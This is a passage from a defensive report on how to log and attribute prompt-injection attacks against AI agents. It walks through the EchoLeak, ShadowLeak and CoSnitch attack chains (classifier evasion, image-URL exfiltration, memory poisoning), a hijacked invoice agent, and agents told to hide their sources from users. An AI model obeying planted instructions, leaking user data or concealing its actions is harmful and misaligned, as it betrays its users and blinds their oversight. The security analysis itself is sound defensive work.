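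The file server can now write:

`10:22:31 user=dana actor=agent-invoice-03 action=read file=payroll.xlsx result=success`

This is the best of the four lines, but a file server may not record it. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token omits the actor and the agent is indistinguishable from Dana. Even when the token includes an actor claim, the server can accept the token without logging the claim.

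Even when everything works, the log doesn't include the supplier's email. The token records that the agent may act for Dana within a certain scope, but not that she asked for the payroll file. The same token would have covered the harmless reads she did want. A hurried reader could take `user=dana` as evidence that she consented, though she never did.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on a business assistant is EchoLeak, which researchers at the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This version of Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. The researchers had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed its fix in May, a month before publication. Ravia sets out the chain:

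1. The attacker sends an email with instructions that seem to address its human recipient. It never mentions AI, and so gets past Microsoft's injection classifier, a model that looks for text of this kind.
2. The email repeats the instructions under headings on employee onboarding, leave of absence and other common topics, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
3. An employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot reads the email along with internal material, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the web address of an image.
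4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service, which the page's security policy permits, and that service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee does not have to click anything. Ravia's account does not cover audit logs, but based on the steps it describes, a customer's records would probably show an email delivered without an attachment, a Copilot question from an employee with permission to access the files, and a request from that employee's browser to a Microsoft address. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have captured the attacker's address and the stolen text, since both were part of the image's address, but one that kept only site names would have recorded a visit to Teams.

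The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its references. Reddy and Gujral class this as a logging failure and link it to NIST's controls on the content, generation and review of audit records. That goes further than their evidence, since they worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack. References in a chat answer are for the reader, so leaving the email out kept the employee from noticing it but does not establish that the audit log omitted it.

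A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had updated its products before the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, affected any customers, and that customers didn't need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports no known exploitation, which is safer wording because the attack leaves so few traces. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

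In a similar attack, Shadowleak, a hidden instruction in a Gmail message made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search the inbox and send the results to the attacker by visiting the attacker's web address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, this visit could be absent from the logs of the user's browser and computer because it came from the provider's servers rather than the user's browser. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there were no known victims.

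### A file access without the file's name

In EchoLeak, the customer's records could be complete and still unhelpful. Copilot's own audit records could also be incomplete, as Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found in July 2025. When Copilot summarises a file for a user, the log normally contains a CopilotInteraction record with the file's name, whereas direct access by the user would produce a FileAccessed record. This distinction is sensible because it shows that the agent was involved. But Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, the access did not appear in the log.

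Pistachio calls the resulting log empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* likewise describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) states more exactly that Copilot's audit event did not capture the name of the file. An investigator who searched for the file would find nothing, while one who searched for the employee might still find a conversation with Copilot, but no sign of what it had read.

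Korman typed the request himself, so this was not an injection, and he worried mainly about an employee who copies files before leaving for a competitor. A planted instruction could presumably have asked for the same omission, and EchoLeak's email made a very similar request, but Korman did not test that. He also found that the gap could occur by chance in an innocent conversation.

Pistachio reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", planned a full fix for 17 August and declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Microsoft first said that it issues these numbers when customers must act to protect themselves. It then said that the flaw fell short of "critical", which Korman accepts is consistent with its policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman objects that organisations rely on these logs in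 investigations and lawsuits, and he is right that an automatic fix is not enough. The fix improved later records, but if a file's name is missing from Copilot's log for the period before it, that is poor evidence that nobody used Copilot to read the file.

Records of changes to agents have had gaps too. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to some settings in Copilot Studio, the product behind Microsoft's invoice-agent example, did not produce the administrative events listed in Microsoft's documentation. A SOC that wants to know when someone alters an agent should make a test change and check that it was logged.

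### CoSnitch

A more recent case also involves a consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, which people can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a link that needed only one click to open Copilot with the attacker's prompt filled in and run it immediately. Copilot then worked in the victim's signed-in session, with permissions the victim had granted. In the tests, it retrieved an email containing a password, encoded the text, and sent it out by "summarising" a web address that contained the encoded text.

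For the mail service, this was an approved application reading a mailbox it had permission to read. Varonis says the outgoing request was indistinguishable at the network level from Copilot's request for any other page. In *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted*, Alger (2026) quotes Varonis researcher Lior Adar as saying that most security products have a blind spot here "because the traffic looks legitimate".

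Varonis sells monitoring products, and its claim of "zero anomalous signals" is too strong. A long string of encoded text sent to a public data-collection site looks odd in any log that includes the full address. The attacker's prompt was also in the original link, after a question mark. Browsers transmit that part of a link, so a proxy that decrypted the victim's traffic could have recorded the whole prompt. Logs that contain only site names would show neither the encoded text nor the prompt.

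Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. In its advisory, CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.8, and credits Varonis and two other researchers. Microsoft lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and says customers don't need to do anything. It says it published the CVE number for transparency.

CoSnitch also included an indirect injection. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make it save the attacker's instruction in its permanent memory, which it reads in every later conversation. The user received a normal summary. Varonis says this produced no log entry that security tools would flag, and that the only record was a list of memories in Copilot's settings. The instruction stayed there until the user deleted it, even after a password change. If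 Copilot acted on it three weeks later, an investigator who examined only that day's conversation would not find the malicious page.

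## What must be recorded about an agent's run?

A useful record has to cover everything the model was working from when it chose an action, including old memory entries like the one in CoSnitch. If the context *c* behind an action consisted of *n* items, such as messages, tool descriptions and stored memories, then:

c = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The log should identify every input the agent received and where it came from. A company can test its logging by picking one tool call at random and trying to rebuild the prompt that led to it from the log.

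### A minimum record

The fields below would pass that test and also let an investigator trace the action into other systems and check whether anyone had authorised it.

| Field | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID and parent step | One ID for the whole run, and the step that started this one | Gathering a run's records and putting them in order |
| User, agent and delegated identity | The person, the agent, and whom the agent was acting for | Telling a person's own actions from an agent's |
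| Model and agent version | The exact model and the version of the agent's configuration | Finding other runs with the same weakness |
| User's request | The full text | Comparing the action with what the user wanted |
| Items read | The source, trust label and content hash of each | Finding the planted text and other runs that read it |
| Tool calls | The name, arguments and result of each | Establishing what the agent did and what data it sent |
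| Tool-description hash | A hash of each tool's description as the model received it | Noticing that a description has changed |
| Memory reads and writes | Each entry, and the run that created it | Tracing an instruction to an earlier conversation |
| Policy decision and human approval | The rule applied, its outcome, who approved and what they saw | Establishing authority |
| Destination | The server, account or recipient that received data | Finding out where the data went |

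A content hash is a short code that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text. Identical texts give the same code, and changing one character gives a different code. Once the SOC has found a malicious email, it can search for the email's hash and list every other run that read the same text. An attacker can defeat this search by changing a word in each copy of the email. The SOC also needs to keep a copy of the text, because nobody can recover a text from its hash, even though copies take up storage and reduce privacy. Copies matter most for web pages, because an attacker can remove the instruction from a page as soon as an agent has followed it.

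The trust label indicates who wrote or vouched for an item, such as the operator, the user, a colleague or an outsider. The harness should assign it from the item's source before the model reads the text. If the model assigned the labels, an attacker could get a trusted label by writing that the planted text came from the operator. Some items have several authors, such as a supplier's email forwarded by a colleague, or a company database containing notes that suppliers typed into a web form. The cautious choice is to label such an item by its least trusted author.

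When a harness summarizes a long conversation to shorten it, the log needs a separate entry for the summary that lists the items it was made from. Otherwise, a later tool call can be traced back only as far as the summary, which the model itself wrote.

An approval is good evidence only if the log includes what the person saw. An analyst who clicked "yes" to "Check supplier details?" did not approve sending thirty invoices. In the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, when a tool's server needs an answer from the user, it returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The server's author writes the question, so the log should contain both the question and the call's arguments.

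Advice from cloud companies usually covers less. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends seven fields: time, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. These would help an investigator find a run and its effects, but they omit the user and everything the agent read. The decision rationale is also weak evidence because, if the model writes it, it may repeat the attacker's cover story after an injection, which in the invoice case was a fraud check. AWS also warns against logging only errors, which matters here because injected actions normally succeed.

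### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records software produces about its own activity, and many monitoring products accept its format. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, a duration and named attributes. Spans with the same trace ID form a tree called a trace. In April 2024 the project set up a group to standardize attribute names for generative AI systems.

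Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by a company that sells a database for such records, gives examples of the resulting traces. Part of the invoice agent's run would look like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent
├── chat model-a
├── tools/call list_invoices        (span from the agent)
│   └── tools/call list_invoices    (span from the tool's server)
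└── chat model-a
```

The tree shows which operations ran inside others, but not which model response contained the tool request, because the model call and the tool call are at the same level. An investigator can link the two by the tool-call ID, which appears in both the tool's span and the text of the model's response. The tree also does not show which item in the context influenced the model. Tracing that requires a provenance graph, which connects pieces of content to actions.

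In principle, the conventions cover much of the minimum record. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the agent's ID and version, the conversation ID, the messages sent to the model, and each tool's name, arguments and result. It has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that generated the response, which may differ when a provider uses a general name for a series of releases.

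OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a span for an agent's invocation to include the type of operation and the model's provider. The agent's ID, name and version are required only when they apply or are available, and recording the messages is "opt-in". An agent can therefore follow the conventions and still produce a trace that shows that list_invoices ran for two seconds, but not how many invoices it fetched.

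Companies have three options for handling content such as prompts. They can leave it unrecorded, which is the default. They can put it in the spans, where size limits apply and anyone with access to the traces can read it. Or they can keep it in a separate store and put only a reference in the span. Greptime reports that the specification recommends the third option for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. In many libraries, a single environment variable controls whether content is recorded, so a SOC should check its setting before assuming that prompts were logged.

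Tool descriptions need a separate check because a trace may omit them. The attribute for tool definitions can hold the full list of tools available to the model, but since the list may be large, OpenTelemetry advises libraries to leave out its non-required parts by default. If a library treats descriptions as non-required, the trace of the invoice run would list all three tools but omit the attacker's text. Another attribute holds the description of a single tool.

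The list has no attribute for the user, a delegated identity, a trust label, a content hash, a memory entry or a human approval. The attribute for retrieved documents, which holds an ID and a relevance score for each document, comes closest to recording sources. A company can add its own attributes, but detection rules that rely on them won't work on another company's records.

The names are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and dropped an older format that produced one event per message. Existing libraries are supposed to keep their old format unless the operator opts into the new one. A company with two agents may therefore receive logs in two formats, and a rule written for one will match nothing in the other, without raising an error.

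OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions were at version 1.41 in May 2026, according to Greptime. The project moved them to their own repository in June. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that as of 21 August the new repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as in development. A company that wants stable field names has to choose a version and require its suppliers to use it.

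### MCP log messages

The Model Context Protocol has a logging feature that a security team could easily mistake for an audit trail. The protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes log messages that a tool's server sends to the agent's side. Each message has a severity level from "debug" to "emergency", an optional name for the part of the server that produced it, and any data the server's author chooses to include. The specification's example reports a failed database connection.

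The server may send these messages only if the agent's side enables them in that particular request, and even then it can send none. In the invoice case, the attacker wrote the server. The messages have no dedicated fields for the user, the arguments or the result. The specification also bans personal identifying information from them, which excludes some of what an investigator would want.

The July revision deprecated Model Context Protocol (MCP) logging, so MCP log messages are a poor basis for new detection. The protocol's *Logging* page for PHP developers gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for servers on the same machine as the agent, standard error output.

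According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026), the same revision also removes session IDs, although OpenTelemetry's *MCP* still lists an attribute for them. Investigators who grouped tool calls by session will need to group them by trace ID instead. The revision also requires the client to resend a request under a new request ID if the connection breaks before a result arrives, so two payment requests in a log may come from one decision by the agent.

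Clients can now also cache a server's list of tools for a period the server sets. A run that uses a cached copy doesn't request the list, so its network records contain no tool descriptions. The harness therefore has to record hashes of the descriptions at the start of each run.

### Copilot's audit record

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot is on by default for customers who have enabled auditing, and it covers custom agents from Copilot Studio as well as Copilot itself. A shortened record, with invented values, looks like this:

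```json
{
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "AgentId": "CopilotStudio.CustomEngine.11fd28b5",
  "AgentVersion": "25.001",
  "AccessedResources": [
    { "Action": "Read", "Name": "Alder-Paper.docx",
      "Status": "Success", "XPIADetected": false }
  ],
  "Messages": [
    { "ID": "1715186983849", "isPrompt": true,
      "JailbreakDetected": false },
    { "ID": "1715186984291", "isPrompt": false }
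  ]
}
```

`AgentId` identifies the agent and its type. `AccessedResources` lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used to answer the request. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry includes the item's ID, location, sensitivity label and type of access, such as read or modify. If a policy blocked the access, the record can also identify the policy.

Two fields concern injection. `XPIADetected` applies to a single resource and is true if Microsoft found a "cross prompt injection attack" in it, its term for indirect injection. `JailbreakDetected` applies to a message from the user and so concerns direct injection. An email with hidden instructions should set only the first flag, which is especially useful because it identifies the suspicious file or email. However, that flag records a detector's verdict, so it can't replace a trust label. EchoLeak's email got past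 Microsoft's classifier, so a flag based on that verdict would presumably have been false, while a label based on the sender would still have marked the email as coming from an outsider.

`Messages` contains only IDs. TechInformed quotes a Microsoft playbook for investigators, published in June 2026: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." For that text, the playbook directs investigators to Purview eDiscovery and DSPM for AI, two other Microsoft products. It describes a true value in `JailbreakDetected` as a potential signal rather than a confirmed attack. It also flags agents that people can use without signing in, whose actions may be hard to tie to a named person.

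Microsoft calls this design "metadata-first". It is reasonable for a log that many administrators can search, since prompts may contain details such as salaries or medical information. But a SIEM that receives only the audit log can't compare an action with the user's request.

The table compares the minimum record with all three formats. "Optional" means the company has to turn the field on or a library may leave it out.

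| Field | OpenTelemetry | MCP log message | Copilot audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID and parent step | Yes | No set field | Not listed |
| User, agent and delegated identity | Agent only | No set field | User and agent |
| Model and agent version | Yes | No set field | Yes |
| User's request | Optional | No set field | Message ID only |
| Items read | Text optional; no trust label or hash | No set field | Name, ID and location; no trust label or hash |
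| Tool calls | Name; arguments and result optional | Whatever the server's author includes | Plug-ins and resources; no arguments |
| Tool-description hash | No; full description optional | No set field | Not listed; plug-in version only |
| Memory reads and writes | No | No set field | Not listed |
| Policy decision and human approval | No | No set field | Policy blocks; no approvals |
| Destination | Server address | No set field | Location of each resource |

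Another Microsoft product, an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, comes closer to the minimum. *Audit Agent Actions* describes its log, which has nine event types, each with a trace ID, a span ID and a parent span ID. The log records a tool's arguments when a call starts and its result when the call ends, with a call ID to pair the two. It also records when a person approves or rejects a proposed action. All of this logging is enabled automatically.

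The documented fields still include no source, trust label or hash for what the agent read, and the event for a model call lists token counts but not text. But the product shows that a supplier can log arguments, results and approvals by default. One likely reason for the difference is that this agent works mostly with technical data, while Copilot reads employees' mail.

### Four places to collect records

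A company can collect records from the agent's own software, from a gateway in front of its tools, from the operating system, or from the systems the tools act on.

The natural place to start logging is the harness, the agent's own software, because it assembles the prompt and usually has access to everything in it. The harness's log should take precedence over the model's account of its own actions, because an injected instruction can influence that account. The EchoLeak email, for example, contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. But the harness's log stops at the tool call. If the tool runs a script, the log may contain "run build.sh, success" and nothing about the forty programs the script started. An agent with broad file permissions might also be able to alter a log on its own machine.

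A gateway is a server that forwards tool calls and can refuse them. It runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't edit its records. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires each HTTP request to name its method and tool in the headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore log "tools/call, list_invoices" without reading the message body, but it must read the body to record arguments, results and tool descriptions. The server that receives the request must reject it if the headers don't match the body, which makes it harder to disguise a call.

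A gateway misses everything that doesn't pass through it. It normally misses the user's request and any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. It also misses calls to tools on the agent's own machine, because those tools can exchange messages with the harness without using the network. A company can reduce what the gateway misses by blocking direct connections from that machine, so that remote tool calls have to go through the gateway or fail.

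The operating system covers what happens after a tool call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built an open-source tool for this that uses eBPF, a way to run small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. It works in five steps:

1. The agent encrypts its traffic to the model. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that do the encrypting and decrypting, in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the text while it is readable. This yields the prompts and responses.
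2. Other probes, in the kernel, record each program that starts, each file it opens and each network connection it makes.
3. A filter discards events from unrelated programs. It keeps the agent's process and all its descendants, however many shells or scripts lie between them.
4. AgentSight links these events to a model response. It uses the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matches between the response and the event, such as the same file name or web address.
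5. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether it looks like an attack.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an injection attack against a coding agent. They told the agent to download and build a C project, whose README file directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent then read `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's accounts, and sent it to a collection server in a command that looked like a step of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole chain from the web page to the outgoing connection. A second model rated it an attack with high confidence. The researchers tested only one attack, which they designed themselves, so the result shows that the records can be captured and joined but provides little evidence of how often the verdicts would be right.

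AgentSight slowed Claude Code only slightly. On three programming tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without, it added 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 percent to the running time.

Zheng and colleagues' claim that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong. Closeness in time and matching names are good clues, but a busy agent can produce both by coincidence. A job the agent schedules for the next day would fall outside the time window, and usually outside the process tree, because the system's scheduler starts it. An agent with full administrator rights might be able to switch off the probes. Programs that don't use a supported encryption library would need different probes.

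AgentSight's larger limit is that it must run on the agent's machine. It suits a coding agent on a company's own servers, but the finance company can't install it in Microsoft's cloud, where the invoice agent runs.

The last collection point is the target system, such as the invoice database or the mail server. Its log comes from neither the agent nor the outside supplier, and it is the best evidence that an action took effect. A tool's result is only what the tool's server reported. If the harness's log shows a sent email that the mail server has no record of, the investigator should look at the tool. The target's log normally doesn't include the prompt, so it needs a link to the logs from the other three collection points.

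### How the trace ID is passed on, and where it is lost

The trace ID provides that link when every system copies it. OpenTelemetry uses a format from the World Wide Web Consortium called Trace Context. An example from the Model Context Protocol project contains this value:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first part is the format's version. The second, 32 characters long, is the trace ID. The third identifies the span that made the call, and the last is a flag indicating that the caller is recording this trace. For a tool call, the value travels as follows:

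1. The harness creates a trace ID when the user's request arrives.
2. For each tool call, it creates a span and puts both IDs in a field named `traceparent`, inside the part of the request called `_meta`.
3. The tool's server reads the field. It starts its own span with the same trace ID and names the harness's span as the parent.
4. The server passes the trace ID on to any database or service that it calls.

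If the server skips the third step, the company gets two unconnected traces, one from the agent and one from the server. This was usual before OpenTelemetry added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in version 1.39. MCP's maintainers have since standardized the field names in a document the project lists as final, but a trace can still break in several places.

The programs on either side of a call may use different names for the same trace field. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, warns that one program might write `traceparent` while another looks for `otel.traceparent`. Some libraries also leave tracing work to the developer. *Server Context*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for Ruby programmers, explains that the library delivers the fields unchanged, but the server's author has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*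 describes a framework that adds the trace ID to outgoing calls, but with the older version of the protocol's Python package, its receiving code covers only servers in the same process as the agent.

Many proxies also fail to log the trace ID, because they record only the address and headers. The ID is in `_meta`, which is part of the message body. A separate proposal covers copying the ID into the headers.

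Older target systems often have no field for an outside ID and assign their own request number. In that case, the tool should return the number and the harness should store it with the call. An analyst can then use it to look up the matching entry in that system's log instead of guessing from timestamps.

Some gaps in the record are deliberate, because monitoring teams often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If they keep one in ten at random, the SOC has a 10 percent chance of finding the trace of any particular injected run. Security records therefore need a separate pipeline that keeps every run.

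A trace also ends when the run does, so when an agent acts on a memory stored in an earlier run, only the record of that memory entry can link the two runs. A trace normally ends at the company's boundary as well, since outside suppliers have no obligation to share their spans. The format also has a `baggage` field for extra values such as a user's ID. A harness should leave this field out of calls to outside suppliers, because they would receive those values.

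### The invoice agent's run in eight records

The following records apply the minimum schema to the invoice case, with Dana as the analyst. The values are invented, and the IDs and hashes are shortened.

```
1  14:05:02 trace=0af7 parent=none type=request
   user=dana agent=agent-invoice-03 agent_version=12 model=model-a
   text="Are Alder Paper's bank details up to date?"

2  14:05:02 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=tool_description
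   tool=enrich source=enrich.example trust=outside
   hash=b81f approved_hash=44d0

3  14:05:02 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=memory_read entries=0

4  14:05:05 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=tool_call
   tool=get_vendor args={"name":"Alder Paper"}
   user=dana actor=agent-invoice-03 policy=allow approval=not_required
   destination=dataverse.example result_trust=internal result_hash=90ce

5  14:05:08 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=tool_call
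   tool=list_invoices args={"status":"unpaid","limit":30}
   user=dana actor=agent-invoice-03 policy=allow approval=not_required
   destination=dataverse.example result_trust=internal result_hash=c35a

6  14:05:13 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=tool_call
   tool=enrich args={"vendor":"Alder Paper","context":"[30 invoices]"}
   user=dana actor=agent-invoice-03 policy=allow approval=not_required
   destination=enrich.example

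7  14:05:15 trace=0af7 parent=6 type=item_read
   source=enrich.example trust=outside hash=7d20 text="validated"

8  14:05:17 trace=0af7 parent=1 type=answer memory_writes=0
   text="Yes, Alder Paper's bank details are up to date."
```

A full log has one entry like record 2 for each tool, but only the enrichment tool's is shown here. Its two hashes differ, so the tool's description has changed since the team approved it. Record 3 rules out an instruction from an earlier conversation. Record 4 is the lookup Dana wanted. In record 5 the agent fetches thirty invoices, although her request in record 1 mentioned one supplier, and in record 6 it sends them to an outside server. The policy allowed every call because each tool was on the approved list.

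The harness could write all eight records. A gateway that read full messages could supply most of records 2 and 4 to 7, but not Dana's question. The database's log would confirm that someone fetched the invoices in record 5. With only the documented fields of Copilot's audit log, the company would have Dana's name, the agent's ID, the names of the plug-ins and perhaps references to the invoices. It would not have the arguments in record 6, which contain the stolen data.

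## How can an investigator show that a piece of content caused an action?

An investigator can rule out any text that the agent read after an action, because it can't have caused that action. This leaves everything the agent read earlier, which in a long run may be hundreds of items. In the eight records of the invoice run, the altered tool description comes before the theft, but so do Dana's question, the operator's instructions and the descriptions of two other tools.

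The last item an agent received before an action isn't always the most likely cause. *AgentSentry* traces a run in which a user wanted an agent to schedule a lunch. The description of an existing calendar event contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. After reading the calendar, the agent looked up a contact and created the lunch event, as the user wanted. Only then did it try to open the mailbox, when the last item it had received was the harmless result of creating the event.

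Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, measured how much less an investigator finds by relying on the order of tool calls. They built a tool that traces attacks through an agent's logs, then replaced its graph with one that only links each tool call to the next. With that change, the tool found the exact log line where the malicious text entered in 74 percent of attacks, down from 91 percent, and recovered 59 percent of the attacker's tool calls, down from 90 percent.

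An investigator can get better evidence from a provenance graph, labels that follow data through the run, replays without the suspect content, and a comparison of the action with the user's request.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph shows a run's pieces of content, reasoning steps and tool calls as points joined by arrows. Each arrow has a type, such as "read by" or "derived from". The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates arrows for influence from arrows for evidential support. A false memory entry can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In the invoice case, the supplier's "validated" reply influenced the agent's answer to Dana, but it was poor evidence that the bank details were right.

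The hard part is linking each action to the content that led to it. If an invoice number appears in one tool's result and then in another tool's arguments, a program can link the two by matching the number. This fails when the calls share no data. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub, and the release page contains a hidden instruction. Between the legitimate steps, the agent registers the attacker's SSH key, reads received emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so a program can't link it to the key by matching data.

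AgentTracer gets around this by using the reasoning that many agents write down before each tool call. An investigator gives it one suspicious call, and it works backward:

1. It finds matching calls in the log and selects the records between the user's request and the suspicious call.
2. A language model reads each piece of reasoning and extracts what the decision was based on (S), the intended operation (A) and the expected result (T). Yao and colleagues write this as r = ⟨S, A, T⟩.
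3. AgentTracer matches each decision to a tool call that succeeded, and draws an arrow from each source to each object that the call returned, created or changed.
4. It marks the arrows that depart from the user's request.
5. Starting at the suspicious call, it follows marked arrows backward. If the path begins at outside content, it reports that content as the source and the path as the attack.

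In the GitHub example, the path should lead from the cleared memory back through the stolen access to the release page. If a path begins anywhere else, AgentTracer doesn't report an injection, because the agent may just have misunderstood its task.

The method's weakness is that it relies on the model's stated reasoning, which Yao and colleagues accept may be unfaithful. They therefore keep a decision only if it matches a real tool call. That check confirms that the call took place, but the model may have made it for a different reason than the one it stated. Some commercial agents don't reveal their reasoning at all, and for those Yao and colleagues expect results closer to the weaker ones from the time-ordered graph.

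*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that also covers what persists between runs. One layer holds models, tools and long-term memory, and another holds the goals, reasoning and actions of each run. An audit query finds a suspicious entry, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks attributes such as permission and user confirmation. The forward trace is useful because a planted memory entry may have affected other runs that nobody has reported.

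Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attack scenarios. These tests show that its graph can represent such attacks, but four scenarios are too few to measure how often it gets them wrong. Yao and colleagues compared Agent-BOM with AgentTracer on 100 attacks. Agent-BOM located the malicious text in 43 of them, and AgentTracer located it in 94. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild competing systems whose full code was unavailable, so some of the gap may come from differences between the rebuilt systems and the originals.

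### Information-flow labels

A graph built after the event has to guess at some of its arrows. The alternative is to carry each item's trust label along as the agent uses the data. Let T(x) be 1 if an item is trusted and 0 if it is not. Anything computed from several items gets the lowest label among them:

T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ))

If an agent adds an amount from the company's database to an amount from a supplier's email, the total is labeled untrusted. Before each tool call, the harness can check the label on every argument. A payment tool might accept an amount from an outside invoice but require the account number to come from the vendor database.

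A model's output depends on its whole context, so once the agent has read one outside email, the formula marks every later argument as untrusted, even a name that Dana typed herself. These labels are correct, but they don't help the investigator determine which content caused the action.

FIDES and CaMeL, two systems that researchers first described in 2025, deal with this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. In CaMeL:

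1. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and returns specific values, such as an amount or a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and applies the company's policy before each tool call.

FIDES labels data by secrecy as well as trust. It can store an untrusted result under a variable name, so the planning model can pass the result to a tool without reading it.

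With this design, if the planning model never saw a supplier's email, an investigator can rule out that the email chose the tool. The email can only have supplied a value, and the label shows which one.

Writing the plan in advance makes the agent less useful, because the plan can't easily adapt to what the agent finds. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6 to 38.0 percent. In runs under attack, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 165. *AttriGuard* promotes a rival system, but some loss of usefulness is to be expected from CaMeL's design.

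Research in 2026 has moved toward tracking individual tool-call arguments, so that one outside value doesn't taint a whole call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes two such systems. PACT gives each argument a rule about who may determine its value, and tracks the value's origin through intermediate steps. Before the agent reads anything from outside, AuthGraph uses the user's request to work out which tools the agent should need and which of them may supply each sensitive argument. It then compares these expectations with the actual run.

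The paper's own system, SARA, marks any outside text that suggests an action, without deciding whether the text is malicious. The mark stays on the suggested action and its arguments in later steps. For example, if the agent saves an attacker's address from an email to a contact list and later reads it from that list, SARA still treats the address as coming from the email. In four main tests on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, at most 0.63 percent of attacks succeeded.

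### Replay without the suspect content

Labels show where a value came from, but they don't establish that a particular sentence changed the model's choice. For that, the investigator can run the model again without the sentence. The influence of content *x* on action *a*, in context *c*, is:

I(x, a) = P(a | c) − P(a | c without x)

The first term is the probability that the model takes the action when the content is present, and the second is the probability that it does so when the content is absent.

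In the invoice case, the investigator restores the context that the model had just before it fetched the thirty invoices and asks for its next tool call 20 times. The harness records each proposed call but doesn't carry it out. In 18 of the 20 replays, the model asks for the unpaid invoices. The investigator then swaps the altered tool description for the version that the finance team approved and runs another 20. This time the model never asks for them. The estimated influence is:

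I = 18/20 − 0/20 = 0.9

With twenty replays, at the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could be as low as 68 percent with the altered description and as high as 17 percent without it. Even then the gap is about 50 percentage points, so chance is a very poor explanation. A single replay of each version could have produced the same contrast by chance.

The result depends on what the investigator removes. Deleting the whole description would also have removed the explanation of what the enrichment tool does, and the agent might not have called the tool for that reason alone. The approved version is a better comparison because it differs only in the suspicious passage. An email usually has no clean earlier version, so the investigator has to cut out the instruction and leave the facts.

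Content with a score near zero may still have caused the action. If an attacker sent the same instruction in two emails, the model may request the invoices in 18 of 20 runs whether or not one of the emails is removed, because the other still carries the instruction. The investigator would have to remove both together to see the effect.

Replays also need the same model, which the provider may have changed or retired by the time the investigation starts. He and colleagues fixed the random seeds and removed as much randomness as the providers allowed, but their results still varied occasionally. They put this down mainly to providers sending requests to different versions or machines.

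### AgentSentry and AttriGuard

AgentSentry and AttriGuard run replays before the agent carries out a proposed call. They are mainly defences, but investigators can later use any replays they save as evidence.

AgentSentry acts whenever a tool returns a result:

1. It saves the agent's state and notes the action that the model proposes for the user's request.
2. It replaces the request with a fixed question, which asks whether any visible content is trying to direct the agent. The model has to quote the passages and name the action they call for.
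3. It deletes the quoted passages and keeps the rest of the content.
4. It repeats the first two steps with the cleaned content.

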